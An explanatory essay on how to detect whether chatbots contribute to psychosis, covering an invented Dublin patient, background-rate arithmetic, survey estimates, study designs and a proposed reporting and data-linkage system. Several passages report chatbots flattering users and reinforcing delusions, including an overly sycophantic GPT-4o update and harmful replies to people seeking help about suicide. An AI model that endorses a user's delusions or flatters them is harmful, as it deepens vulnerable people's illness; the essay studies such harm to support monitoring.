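Daniel, an invented patient, is a 24-year-old student in Dublin with no psychiatric history. He starts using a popular general-purpose chatbot to help with an essay. Within a month he is sleeping three hours a night and believes he has found a hidden code in European bank transfers. The chatbot calls his work extraordinary. His mother takes him to hospital, where doctors diagnose a first episode of psychosis, and he goes home after three weeks.

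If Daniel or his mother mentions the chatbot, the doctor may write its name in Daniel's notes. The note stays in the hospital's records. If Daniel had started a new medicine that month, the doctor could have reported it to the Irish medicines regulator the same day.

The company's classifier may flag some of his messages, which would add him to that week's percentage of flagged users. He may also have given the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up. When he enters hospital his messages stop, which looks the same to the company as a customer losing interest.

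His mother then emails the company about the hospital stay, and the company has to decide whether its model is reasonably likely to have contributed. If the answer is yes and the company follows the EU's code, it has 15 days to send a first report to the AI Office. If it decides that Daniel would have fallen ill anyway, the office may never hear about his case.

If Daniel lived in London, the company would have no duty to tell the MHRA about his illness, because it does not sell the chatbot as a medical device. If he lived in Los Angeles, his illness would be far too small an event for SB 53 to require a report. The yearly count under SB 243 would include him only if the chatbot had referred him to a crisis service, and he never mentioned suicide.

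His mother could also write to the Human Line Project, which would then have her account but probably not his medical records. A newspaper is less likely to cover the story, because Daniel survived and nobody is suing. If one did, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database might each create an entry from the article. Years later, researchers searching the hospital's notes might find his case, and the OECD's monitor might log their study as another incident.

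Daniel could therefore appear in the records as a flagged user, a regulator's report, a mother's account, a news story, two database entries and a patient in a study. These records share no case number, so someone adding them up could count him seven times. If his mother never sends the email and his doctor never asks about chatbots, the only record might be a flag on an inactive account.

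## Telling a real signal from coincidence

Daniel, the invented student in Dublin, might have become psychotic without a chatbot. Young people developed psychosis long before chatbots existed, and so many now use them that many of those who fall ill will be users by coincidence. To find out whether chatbots cause additional cases, researchers have to estimate how many users would have become psychotic anyway.

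Vaccine regulators do this with observed-versus-expected analysis. After a mass vaccination campaign, some people will develop a serious illness within weeks purely by chance. Regulators estimate how many with a simple formula:

expected cases = people exposed × background rate × time at risk

The background rate is how often the illness occurs without the vaccine, and the time at risk is the period in which the vaccine could plausibly cause it. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) uses both to calculate that 10 million people would have 7.71 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in the six weeks after vaccination even if the vaccine did nothing. This implies a background rate of about 0.67 per 100,000 people a year.

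Regulators then compare this number with the number of reported cases. According to *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany*, the national regulator assumes there is a signal and investigates further when reports significantly exceed the expected number. Analysts can also estimate in advance both the coincidental cases and the additional ones to expect if the vaccine is a cause, as Deeks, Lim and colleagues did during Ontario's 2009 swine flu campaign (*Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, 2011).

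The method has a mixed record. The European Medicines Agency required makers of COVID-19 vaccines to use it to check for new side effects, at first every month. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it uncovered no confirmed new side effects. The researchers all work for vaccine makers, which found the task a burden, but their example of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) supports them. Companies had checked for it from the outset and found no overall excess. Israel's health ministry noticed the problem from cases in young men, and the excess appeared in the numbers only when analysts separated people by age and sex. An excess in one small group can disappear in the total, so a similar analysis of chatbots should look at young, heavy users separately.

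False alarms are also common. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the approach on illnesses that vaccines do not cause. Most analyses wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of them. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

### Coincidence among a billion users

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of how often people aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The average was 26.6 per 100,000 people a year. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives a rough number of people exposed:

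1,000,000,000 × 26.6/100,000 × 1 year = 266,000

If chatbots had no effect, about 266,000 users would still have a first episode of psychosis each year, or 5,100 in an average week. Journalists looking for people who became psychotic soon after long conversations with a chatbot would therefore have many cases to find even if chatbots caused none of them. Coincidence can explain the timing of such cases, but it does not excuse a chatbot's bad replies.

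The 266,000 is very approximate. Individual studies found rates from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90 in the United States, which would give between 63,000 and 900,000 cases. The expected number also depends on users' ages. One multinational study found a rate of 44.2 at ages 18–24 and 5.5 at ages 60–64, so a product popular with students will have more coincidental cases than one popular with pensioners.

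The method researchers use to count cases can affect the measured rate almost as much as the population they study. For psychoses not linked to mood disorders, Jongsma and colleagues found an average rate of 17.4 in studies of people arriving at services for the first time and 90.9 in population registers. An analyst who compared the number of cases observed in a register with the number expected from first-contact studies could find a fivefold excess that did not exist.

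The number of users also changes quickly. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That growth alone would raise the expected number of cases by a fifth. In a count of users, someone who asks for one recipe a week also counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

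Even an accurate expected number would be of little use yet, because nobody has the observed number to compare it with. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, of which 102 described delusions. Comparing those 102 with the expected 266,000 would make chatbots seem to protect strongly against psychosis. Serradell and colleagues describe how vaccine makers allowed for missing reports by assuming that people had reported only a half or a quarter of cases. For chatbots the share could be far below 1%, since most users who become psychotic have no reason to connect their psychosis with a chatbot. A fair comparison would have to count every first episode among users, whether or not anyone blamed a chatbot.

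### What a small effect would look like

Suppose 40% of a population use chatbots, and using them raises the risk of a first episode by 10%. The total number of cases then rises by 40% of 10%, or 4%.

In a region that expects 200 first episodes a year, a 4% increase means eight extra cases. But the yearly total typically varies by chance by about the square root of the expected number, or 14 cases here, so 208 cases would look like an ordinary year. A country that expects 10,000 cases would have 400 extra, which would stand out because chance variation there is only about 100. At the average rate, a region with 200 cases a year would have about 750,000 people aged 18 to 64, and a country with 10,000 would have about 38 million.

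| Increase in risk among users | Extra cases where 200 are expected (chance variation about 14) | Extra cases where 10,000 are expected (chance variation about 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 400 |
| 50% | 40 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 80 | 4,000 |

If chatbots doubled the risk of psychosis, researchers could detect the change within a year in a single region with good records. A 10% increase would be too small to detect there, but among a billion users it would mean about 27,000 more people developing psychosis every year.

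These calculations assume that cases occur independently, that records include all of them, and that users would otherwise have had the same risk as everyone else. They also assume that analysts know exactly how many cases to expect, which is the least realistic assumption. A larger population reduces chance variation, from 7% of the total in the region to 1% in the country, but it does not reduce a 4% error in the background rate.

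Many things could change the rate by that much over a few years, including migration, drug use, a new clinic for early psychosis or a change in how doctors diagnose it. Any of these could produce a rise that looks like harm from chatbots. If the underlying rate fell by 4% while chatbots added 4%, the total would stay almost level and the harm would go unnoticed.

The pandemic makes it harder to choose a baseline. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study of a vaccine against a respiratory virus, compared three possible baseline periods because COVID-19 and the vaccinations against it might have changed how often people fell ill. A study of chatbots would have the same problem, since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It would also be harder to date exposure, because each vaccination has a known date and a short risk period after it, while chatbots spread gradually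 over several years and people use them on and off. Even a real effect might therefore look like a slow trend.

### Why published estimates disagree

In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers to estimate how common AI psychosis is (*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Astral Codex Ten). To avoid attracting people who already knew of a case, he asked readers of a discussion thread on his blog to decide whether to take part before they learned the subject.

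Alexander received 4,156 responses. The main question was whether the respondent or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, where "close" meant family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, which made 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

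He then sorted the 60 cases that respondents had described clearly enough and that seemed at least somewhat psychotic:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia, or bipolar disorder.
- 19 had no known psychosis before but had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal.
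- 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.

Counting only the last group, a tenth of the total, gave him a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

Alexander tested the method by also asking how many people close to the respondents were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers were near the true rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels), which suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess. However, respondents who know a friend's name may not know about a stay in a psychiatric hospital, because the family may keep it secret. Alexander acknowledges that his survey could detect only cases obvious to friends and that his readers are unusual, and he offers the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

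The strict estimate depends on six people, and a repeat of the survey could easily find three cases or ten by chance alone. The estimate also doesn't show that chatbots caused the six illnesses. At the average background rate, about 166 of the 623,400 people would have a first episode in any year, and it would not be surprising if six of them had used a chatbot heavily beforehand. If chatbots did cause all six, they would have raised the number of first episodes by about 4%, which is too small a rise to detect in a region with 200 cases a year.

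Other estimates measure something else entirely.

| Estimate | Who counts as a case | Out of whom | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | Anyone whose friend, relative or colleague saw signs of AI psychosis | An assumed 623,400 people | About a year | 1 in 8,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | Those with no known risk factor who seemed fully psychotic | The same people | About a year | 1 in 100,000 |
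| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 1 in 7,700 |
| OpenAI | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania | All ChatGPT users that week | One week | 1 in 1,400 |
| Jongsma and colleagues | People with a first psychotic disorder from any cause | People aged 18 to 64 | One year | 1 in 3,800 |

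OpenAI's figure is the highest partly because it includes false alarms and people who have been ill for decades. The Vanderbilt figure is almost the same as Alexander's loose one only by coincidence. Vanderbilt's is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while Alexander's is a share of the general public over about one year.

Bergson and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Their figure is a share of patients, so it cannot confirm a share of messages. If Vanderbilt had treated another 215,712 patients, all for mild anxiety, its percentage would have halved even though chatbots had harmed the same number of people.

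### When the illness comes first

A link between chatbot use and psychosis could also reflect reverse causation, where the early stages of illness lead people to use chatbots more. Schizophrenia usually follows a period of milder symptoms, often in the late teens or early twenties, when people may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and look for explanations of strange experiences. All of these could lead them to talk to a chatbot more. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) warns that in the reported cases an existing vulnerability may be driving the illness, while the chatbot only supplies the content of the delusion.

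Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans shows how misleading this could be. Among those who had used AI, 22% of people at elevated risk of psychosis used it several times a day, compared with 13% of all users. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on psychosis, and that everyone who later becomes psychotic comes from the elevated-risk group and uses AI as much as the rest of that group. Then 22% of new patients would use AI several times a day, and these heavy users would appear about 80% more likely than other users to become psychotic, a false effect eight times as large as the 10% increase in the earlier example.

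Comparing users with non-users might be less misleading. Buck and Maheux found almost the same average score for psychosis risk in people who had tried AI (13.9) and people who never had (13.1). But only 106 participants had never tried it, and young adults who avoid AI are becoming harder to find.

*An Echo Chamber of One* calls for long-term studies of people who are already affected, but these would start too late to show whether the illness or the heavy use came first. Researchers would have to record chatbot use before anyone falls ill and then follow people for years. Even then, early symptoms may have started before the study did. And if illness leads to more chatbot use and chatbot use worsens illness, a study that tested for only one of these effects would miss the other.

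### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can avoid comparing heavy users with very different people by comparing each person's periods of heavy use with that person's other periods. *Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan* uses this method, which vaccine researchers call a self-controlled case series. It includes only people who had the illness being studied and tests whether the illness began unusually often soon after vaccination.

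A hypothetical chatbot study might include 300 people who each had a first episode during the same year. Each used a chatbot heavily for 13 weeks of that year and lightly or not at all for the other 39. If heavy use made no difference, about a quarter of the episodes, or 75, would begin in the heavy weeks. If 120 did, the weekly rate would be twice as high during heavy use. Genes, childhood and sex could not explain the difference, because they stayed the same for each person all year.

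Early symptoms could still create a misleading link between chatbot use and illness, since they change from week to week. Hospital treatment can also distort the comparison, because a patient on a ward may stop using the chatbot, leaving few weeks of heavy use after the illness begins. Researchers could date the illness from its first symptoms instead of from admission, and leave out the weeks immediately before. But if a chatbot causes harm gradually over those weeks, they would be discarding the evidence of it. The design would therefore suit a sudden effect, such as mania after several nights without sleep, better than a delusion that grew over months.

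### Comparing one chatbot with another

Chatbots differ in how they respond to a person who is losing touch with reality. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 widely used models with the same 30-message script, in which a simulated user moves gradually from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The models' behaviour followed four patterns, each linked to a different way of doing harm. If these differences affect users' health, users of some products should fall ill more often than users of others.

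If researchers compared users of different chatbots, the general differences between users and non-users would not matter, but they would still have to adjust for hours of use, age, previous illness and what people use the chatbot for. They could conclude very little without figures on use. For example, ChatGPT was the named product in 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, which might be more or less than its share of the hours that patients spent with chatbots. Researchers would not need those figures if they compared reports alone, as the proportional reporting ratio does for drugs, but publicity about one company could distort the result.

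Statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for the fact that people choose their chatbots. A companion app may attract lonely people, and someone with grandiose ideas may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so the most agreeable chatbot could have the sickest users even if it made none of them ill. Comparing products would also miss any harm that they all cause equally, for example by keeping people awake.

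### Using the dates of model changes

Reverse causation is much less of a problem when a company changes a chatbot for everyone at once, because no user's illness determines when the change happens. If psychosis among users rises or falls soon afterwards, but does not change among similar people whom the change didn't affect, the model is a plausible cause. GPT-4o has four such dates, though none is ideal.

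OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but a simple before-and-after comparison says little, because chatbot use and publicity were growing too.

In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The change was abrupt, but the update had been available for only a few days. A region with 200 first episodes a year would have about two in four days. Even a doubling of risk would add only about two more, and those cases would not appear together because people often see a doctor weeks after they fall ill.

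The change in August 2025 is more promising. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Researchers could measure the change in the rate of psychosis among free users, who had lost GPT-4o, and subtract the change among subscribers, who could still choose it. This would cancel out stable differences between the two groups, such as income, and any trend they shared.

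Several things would make the result harder to interpret. Many subscribers presumably moved to GPT-5 anyway, and those who went back to GPT-4o had chosen it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who regarded GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, so losing it could have made some of them unwell. By October, OpenAI was also redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a subscriber who selected GPT-4o might not have received its replies in the conversations most relevant to harm.

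OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so that was at most about 900,000 people. A group that size would ordinarily have about 20 first episodes a month. Even if GPT-4o had doubled their risk, removing it would have prevented only about 20 cases a month worldwide.

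## What an adequate early-warning system would need

To find out whether a change to a chatbot affects its users' health, researchers need records of who used it and who fell ill, both starting before the change. At present, doctors rarely see their patients' conversations with chatbots, and the AI companies that hold those conversations seldom learn which users ended up in hospital. *An Echo Chamber of One* describes this gap and proposes a loop modelled on drug safety. Clinicians would detect cases, reporting channels would collect them, and researchers and companies would work out what went wrong and change the models. Regulators would then check that the changes had been made.

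### Existing proposals

The idea of monitoring algorithms the way drugs are monitored predates the worry about chatbots. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021. Embí (2024) defines it as evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, developed the comparison with drug monitoring in detail, from report forms to tests of causation. Both had in mind medical software, such as programs that read eye scans. General chatbots are not medical software, even when people confide in them.

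*Digital Adverse Events* covers ordinary chatbots. It defines a digital adverse event as any unintended psychological harm that follows contact with a digital system, whether or not the system caused it. It proposes classifying each event by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. An hour's irritation with a chatbot could meet this definition, so anyone using it to count events would first have to set a minimum severity.

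In April 2026 the American Medical Association asked Congress to require safety monitoring and adverse-event reporting for chatbots used in mental health care. It did not specify in its announcement who would receive the reports. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), an expert workshop for the World Health Organization had already called for measures covering all generative AI, whether or not its makers intend it for mental health, and for tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Dohnány and colleagues also want monitoring to cover general chatbots. The broader scope is right because the patients in the published case reports were mostly using general assistants.

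### Deciding what counts as a case

Regulators counted suicidal thoughts in people taking varenicline without defining a new disorder. A system for detecting chatbot harms could likewise count known illnesses in chatbot users, but it would need a precise case definition, because a vague one easily causes confusion. In one survey, a third of mental health professionals said they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports this as a third having encountered someone who used AI for mental health purposes, a group that could include people whom a chatbot helped.

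A workable case definition could cover any new or clearly worse episode of psychosis, mania, suicidal behaviour or other serious psychiatric illness in someone who was using a chatbot when it began. It should not require proof that the chatbot caused the episode, because assessors can judge that later. People with delusions about AI but no known chatbot use would go in a separate group, since including them would have doubled the count at Vanderbilt.

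Each case could receive one grade for the evidence of illness and another for the evidence of chatbot use, because a report may have good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other.

| Grade | Evidence of the illness | Evidence of chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| A | A clinician examined the person and looked for drugs and physical illness | A dated transcript or account record |
| B | Medical notes or a detailed account describe specific symptoms | The person or a relative names the product and gives rough dates |
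| C | A brief account mentions a breakdown or strange beliefs | The account mentions a chatbot but gives no dates |

Ms. A, the San Francisco patient who believed her dead brother had left behind a digital self, would get an A for both. Most accounts sent to the Human Line Project, the Canadian support group, would get lower grades. Pairs of clinicians read 185 of them for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* and agreed in 71% of cases on whether the person had delusions. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement, and only 0.35 on whether this was the person's first mental illness. Analysts should therefore repeat any important comparison using only the best-documented cases. If a pattern then disappears, it may have come from the poor reports, or there may be too few good ones left to show it.

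### The report form

The Human Line Project asks relatives and friends which chatbot the person used, whether that person thought it was conscious, whether they withdrew from other people and what harm followed. Its form has no questions about the model version, sleep, drugs or psychiatric history. Only 9% of the accounts from relatives and friends recorded a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users' own accounts. Some relatives may not have known of a diagnosis, and others may have left it out because they weren't asked.

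A fuller form would cover the details that investigators lacked, or had to untangle, in earlier cases.

| What the form asks | Why it matters | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model version and dates | A company can change the model without changing the product's name | Ms. A's two episodes involved different versions of ChatGPT |
| Hours of use, including at night | This is the nearest thing to a dose | Company totals count an all-night user and someone wanting a recipe equally |
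| Memory settings | A chatbot that remembers past chats may carry a delusion into new ones | ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month as its most flattering update |
| Transcript, if the user agrees | It shows who first raised an odd idea | Tic clinics had to rely on patients' memories of what they had watched |
| Sleep before the first symptoms | Lost sleep can bring on mania | Ms. A had gone without sleep before both episodes |
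| Medicines and other drugs | They may explain the illness | One man whose chatbot supported his delusions had become manic after taking a substance |
| Personal and family psychiatric history | It helps to separate a new illness from a relapse | More than half of the news articles about chatbot harm left out personal history |
| Dates of the first symptoms and of the first heavy use | Heavy use may itself be an early symptom | Young people at elevated risk of psychosis already use chatbots more |
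| What happened after stopping or restarting | Recovery or relapse is evidence about the cause | Some varenicline patients recovered within days of stopping |
| What prompted the report | Publicity can bring in old or doubtful cases | Reports about varenicline followed news of a musician's death |

Many people would give up on a form this long. Drug regulators accept very short reports, and a system for reporting chatbot harms should too, then ask for the rest afterwards. Doctors could collect more at the first visit. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that they take a "technological history", much as they ask about alcohol. They would ask whether the patient has named the chatbot or fallen in love with it, whether its answers have influenced important decisions, and how the patient copes without it.

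Chatbots could be monitored much as drugs are, even though they change often and have no fixed dose. Drug reports record the batch number, and chatbot reports could record the model version for the same purpose. Users often cannot tell which version answered them, so companies should attach a code to each conversation that users can copy into a report. Reports could also record hours of use, which is a cruder measure than milligrams but would at least separate light users from heavy ones.

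A deeper difference is that two people using the same model can have entirely different conversations, whereas everyone who takes a pill from the same batch gets the same chemical. This makes the transcript especially important, and having it gives investigators an advantage that drug assessors lack. Balendran and colleagues recommend trying to reproduce an AI system's error under controlled conditions. Investigators could give a reported conversation to the same model several hundred times, count how often it endorses the delusion, and then repeat the test on the next version. This would measure the chatbot's behaviour, not its effect on the patient, and would work only if companies kept retired models available for testing.

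### Reports from users, families and doctors

People rarely report a delusion while they still believe it. Loss of insight, meaning failure to recognise the beliefs as a symptom, appeared in the Human Line accounts from relatives and friends more often than in users' own, by 38 percentage points. A system that collected reports only from users would miss many of the most severe cases.

Families miss other cases. Young people themselves sent 12 of the 13 accounts about people under 18. According to SmarterArticles, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle schoolers and found that they used chatbots for reasons they would not tell their parents or teachers. Teenagers therefore need a way to report harm that does not go through an adult.

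*An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. This would be quicker than building a new channel, and a doctor unsure whether a drug or a chatbot caused the harm could report both in one place. Companies should have to forward each report they receive, separately and by a deadline. Otherwise reports can end up in an appendix, as Pfizer's 150 reports of suicide did. Every case also needs a single number, so that a patient like Daniel is not counted seven times.

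Transcripts are harder to handle because they may contain the most private things a person has ever written. *AI chatbots and mental health* (Henry) reports that the AMA also asked Congress to limit how long companies keep sensitive information and to let users delete their chat histories. These protections are good but could destroy evidence that the AMA's proposed safety monitoring would need. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) illustrates the opposite problem with Nico, an invented patient who tells a chatbot about thoughts he hides from his therapist. When his family raises the alarm, his care team cannot see what he wrote or how the chatbot replied.

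A reasonable compromise would let people keep deleting their conversations, but allow anyone who reports a harm to have the company preserve the relevant ones and release them to investigators. Relatives could report a harm without a transcript. They should be able to obtain one only if the user consents, or if the user has died and a court or coroner approves. Some cases would remain unresolved as a result. *An Echo Chamber of One* tentatively suggests secure logs for later review, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The compromise seems better than requiring companies to keep such logs for every user.

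### Clinics that already know what to expect

Tic specialists noticed a surge within months because they knew how many patients they usually saw and what those patients were like. An early-warning system for chatbots would need sentinel clinics, a fixed group of clinics that count the same things in the same way for years. Early-psychosis services would be an obvious choice, along with some emergency departments, adolescent clinics and eating-disorder clinics.

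Sentinel clinics would ask every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use, whether or not staff suspected a link. When clinicians at Vanderbilt noticed more patients with delusions about AI, as Psychiatric News Alert reports, they could search only what earlier doctors had happened to write down. The clinics would also record chatbot use among patients with unrelated conditions, to show how common it is among people of the same age. If the background rate were stable enough, fifty early-psychosis services that each saw 200 first episodes a year might together detect a 10% rise in risk among chatbot users that a single service would miss.

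These counts would also help distinguish a real rise in harms from the effects of publicity. In the Human Line accounts that gave a date, most harms began between April and September 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* notes that OpenAI's excessively flattering update and ChatGPT's memory across chats both arrived that April, but that growing use could also explain the pattern. The reporting process could explain it too, because newspapers began covering such cases in May and the group's form opened in August, when people would have remembered recent events best. If sentinel clinics had been running, analysts could have checked whether the number of new patients rose at the same time. A surge of reports with no change at the clinics would suggest publicity, though the clinics could miss a small real effect.

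### Usage data from companies

Reports and patient counts mean little without figures on use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that recorded incidents can rise because people report more of them, more people use the product, or each use has become more dangerous. To separate these causes, they estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

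| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

By these estimates, the number of harmful replies rose by about 70% while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Both figures matter, because the first reflects the burden on the public and the second reflects whether the product is improving. Someone looking only at the database would conclude instead that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

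The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had such conversations each week, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that figure to every chatbot throughout both years. Their estimates of harmful replies came from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. When they allowed for uncertainty, they found a 59% chance that the number of people exposed rose while the risk per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. They also counted harmful replies, and nobody knows how many of those led to an injury.

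Companies could replace most of this guesswork with weekly figures for each model version, broken down by country, age group, hours of use and time of day. They may object that the figures are commercially sensitive, but a regulator can keep them confidential, as drug regulators do. Voluntary publication is unreliable. For example, OpenAI published estimates of users with possible signs of illness in 2025, but did not include new ones in its February 2026 update.

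*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymised data on harms with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. These are worth including because investigators need to know what usually happens after a worrying conversation. But investigators could not tell from fully anonymous data which users later went to hospital.

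### An independent body that can link the records

The FDA's Sentinel System can rely on insurers and health systems because their records show both the drug and the illness. For chatbots, hospitals have the diagnoses and AI companies have the usage data. Somebody has to join them, which could work as follows:

1. Each company and health service replaces a person's identifying details with a code, using the same secret formula, so that the same person has the same code in both sets of records.
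2. The company sends the codes with hours of use, model versions and settings, but no conversations.
3. The health service sends the codes with diagnoses and dates.
4. An independent body matches the codes on a secure computer and publishes only totals.

The company would never see a diagnosis, nor would the hospital see anyone's chatbot use. Matching would fail for people who use false details, share an account or don't log in. Linking everyone's records would need a strong legal basis and public trust, so the body could begin with volunteers, including people who have not been ill.

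The system should be independent of AI companies, because a company that investigates its own product has an interest in the result. A policy summary from Stanford recommends both reporting requirements and trusted outside evaluators for chatbots used for mental health. A medicines regulator could sensibly run the whole system, since its staff already assess uncertain reports, though it would have to hire people who understand AI models. It would also need the legal power to demand data and a duty to publish its findings, so that doctors learn of a suspected harm before they have seen several cases themselves.

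### Harms that nobody has named

Software that screens only for signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent will miss other harms. The Danish researchers avoided this problem by searching clinical notes for mentions of chatbots instead of symptoms, so they found patients with eating problems as well as delusions.

An early-warning system could copy this by having clinicians read the free-text part of a random sample of reports each month, without a checklist. AI models could group similar accounts across all the reports, but people should read some of the accounts that fit no group, because a new harm may at first appear in only two or three.

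The system should also record broad outcomes that require no theory about the illness, such as a hospital stay, a lost job, a broken relationship or several nights without sleep. Of the Human Line accounts, 57% described isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a lost job. Doctors might disagree for years about how to diagnose a new kind of harm, but the hospital stays and lost jobs would show up straight away.

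Every few months, analysts could compare how often each outcome was reported for each product with how often it was reported for the others, as disproportionality analysis does for drugs. With 20 chatbots and 30 outcomes, they would make 600 comparisons, and about 30 would look unusual by chance at the conventional 5% threshold. An unusual result alone would therefore not justify publicity, but it should lead someone to read the underlying reports and check whether the pattern continues in the next period.

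All of this would still miss some harms. If chatbots made every user sleep 20 minutes less, nobody would file a report, and comparing products would show nothing if they all had the same effect. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or too diffuse to report. Surveys that follow the same people for years could also measure emotional dependence, which usually doesn't send people to a hospital.

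### Recording chatbot use without a new diagnosis

The Danish team had to search for 20 misspellings of "ChatGPT" because no code for chatbot use existed. A health service could create one for clinicians to record alongside the ordinary diagnosis, perhaps among the DSM's codes for circumstances that are not disorders. Daniel's record would then show "first-episode psychosis" with a note that chatbot use may have contributed.

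The code should have separate options for a chatbot that may have contributed, a delusion that is only about AI, and chatbot use that seems irrelevant. It should also let doctors record that a patient does not use chatbots, because otherwise asking more patients will look like an increase in harm. Suppose chatbot use may have contributed to illness in 10% of 1,000 patients each year. If doctors ask 300 of them in the first year and 900 in the second, they will record about 30 cases and then about 90, even though that share has not changed. If they also record everyone they asked, the rate among those patients will be about 10% in both years.

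Such a code fits current professional opinion. In the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey, 62% of respondents called the term "AI psychosis" misleading but still found the phenomenon concerning. The code also avoids giving patients a label that could change how they see themselves, as "Tourette syndrome" may have done for some teenagers with tics. Some doctors would still use the code carelessly. Insurers or employers might also misuse it, so it needs the same confidentiality as the rest of the record.

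### From inquiry to withdrawal

Regulators could investigate varenicline, warn people about it or take it off the market, but they could not change the molecule. Regulators of chatbots have an extra option because AI companies can change their chatbots.

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A cluster of similar reports or an unexplained excess | The body requests transcripts and usage figures and questions sentinel clinics | Staff time and some loss of privacy |
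| Warning | Well-documented cases with plausible timing | Doctors and users learn who may be at risk, such as people with past mania | Some people give up a chatbot that helps them |
| Model change | Tests in which the chatbot reinforces symptoms, or worse outcomes with one version | The company changes how the model replies, or limits memory or very long sessions | A less useful or less friendly product |
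| Withdrawal | Strong evidence of serious harm that no smaller change would prevent | The company removes a model or feature, for everyone or for a group such as children | Many people lose something they value |

A regulator need not take these steps in order. Publicity about varenicline may have kept smokers from a drug that would have helped them quit, but most users might never notice a small change to how a chatbot handles implausible claims. The company could therefore make that change before any public warning. If it introduced the change for a random half of users first, researchers could also learn whether it worked.

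Every warning and restriction should have a date by which the body must renew, weaken or remove it, and a study with results due before then. Varenicline kept its boxed warning for seven years, and a chatbot would go through many generations in that time.

### When to act on incomplete evidence

A regulator can rarely wait for certainty, so it has to compare two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a suspected harm is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and H the harm that the action would avert if the alarm is real, after subtracting the action's own costs. Acting does more good than harm on average when

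p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + H)

The smaller the downside of acting and the worse the harm, the less certain the regulator needs to be. C and H must be in the same unit, which in the examples below is one first episode of psychosis. The numbers are invented, except for the background rate.

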